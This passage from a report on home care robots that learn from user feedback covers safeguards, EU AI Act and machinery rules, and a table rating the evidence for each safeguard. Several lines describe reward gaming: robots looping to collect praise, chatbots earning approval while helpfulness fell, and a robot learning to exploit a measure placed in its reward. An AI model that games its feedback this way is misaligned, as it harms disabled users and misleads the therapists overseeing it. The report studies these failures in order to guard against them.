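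The robot can also learn more slowly when a teacher becomes less reliable. A simple rule would multiply the step size by 2C − 1, which is 1 for a teacher who is always right and 0 for one who presses at random. At C = 0.6, this reduces a step size of 0.1 to 0.02. The coach that switched to easy exercises after three false presses would then need 15, but it would also need 15 sincere complaints. The rule therefore gives less influence to people whose disability makes their presses unreliable. Even if learning stops, the robot must still obey a command to stop moving.

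A saved copy of an earlier policy lets someone undo unwanted changes that other safeguards missed. Beierling and Vollmer included this option in the minigolf experiment, where 87.5% of people saved a shot and half returned to one. They found no measurable link between either action and success, possibly because people go back to a saved shot when the robot is doing badly, which would hide any benefit. In a home, the designer should keep a copy that a therapist or the user has checked, since last week's policy may already contain the fault. The software must also exclude the feedback that caused the problem, or the robot may learn the same behaviour again.

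Gamed feedback can be consistent, so it may not trigger any of these safeguards. Somebody should therefore check the robot against a measure it doesn't optimise, such as a monthly strength test for the coach's user. In Meta's experiment, a separate helpfulness score fell as the chatbots earned more hearts. The measure works best if the designer keeps it out of the reward, since the robot could otherwise learn to exploit it too. Testing takes a therapist's time, and someone must have the authority to act on the result.

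### Legal rules and safety standards

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and the authorities' enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Act covers the use of a system as well as its sale, so behaviour that a robot learns at home could break the rule even if its maker never intended it. A robot coach that only offers easy exercises probably wouldn't break it unless the harm was significant.

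Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. Under Article 43, a substantial change to such a system requires a new safety assessment unless the maker planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. This favours robots that learn within limits set in advance.

These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Annex III includes emotion recognition, so a robot that infers reward from its user's facial expressions may have to meet the earlier deadline. A system on the market by the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.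 It is unclear whether one robot's learning from one user counts as such a change, since the assessment is for each type and model.

Some learning software may fall outside the high-risk category, which includes AI that serves as a safety component of certain products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), "safety function" does not include software intended only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. A maker might argue that software for adjusting a spoon's speed is only a convenience, but the argument would be weak if a wrong speed could injure someone.

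Care robots that count as machinery rather than medical devices are regulated separately. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which the Northern Ireland Assembly says will apply from 20 January 2027. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation already comes close to making fixed safety limits a legal requirement. It requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, and it forbids changes to their settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes made during learning.

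The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, and its replacement was still a final draft in June 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the new edition as covering functional safety and physical contact between people and robots, but not medical applications. The description doesn't mention robots that keep learning after they are sold. A maker using the standard would be wise to test the most extreme behaviour the robot could learn, as well as how it behaves when it leaves the factory.

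The ratings in the table below refer to evidence that a safeguard works, not evidence that the failure exists.

| Failure | Safeguards | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot repeats a loop to collect praise | Treat feedback as a message, or use myopic learning | Fairly strong in simulated tasks with human teachers; untested in care |
| The user presses the wrong button | Adapted switches, confirmation and undo | Weak: mostly calculation |
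| A late press reaches the wrong action | Longer actions, pauses and personal timing | Limited: longer actions helped on two real robots |
| The software counts silence as approval | A "no opinion" button, and no learning from unrated steps | Weak: no direct comparison |
| The robot misunderstands what a signal refers to | Corrections, direct controls and targeted questions | Moderate for corrections, limited for questions; mostly young adults |
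| The user's wishes change | Questions, change detection and a saved policy | Weak: no long trial |
| Approval rises without any benefit | A minimum for measured benefit, and an independent review | Limited: replayed exercise data and chatbot experiments |
| The robot makes dangerous mistakes while learning | Practice in a simulator, and fixed safety limits | Limited for simulators; limits are sound in principle if they cover the hazard |
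| A carer's aims replace the user's | Separate records, and a refusal that always stops the robot | No direct test |
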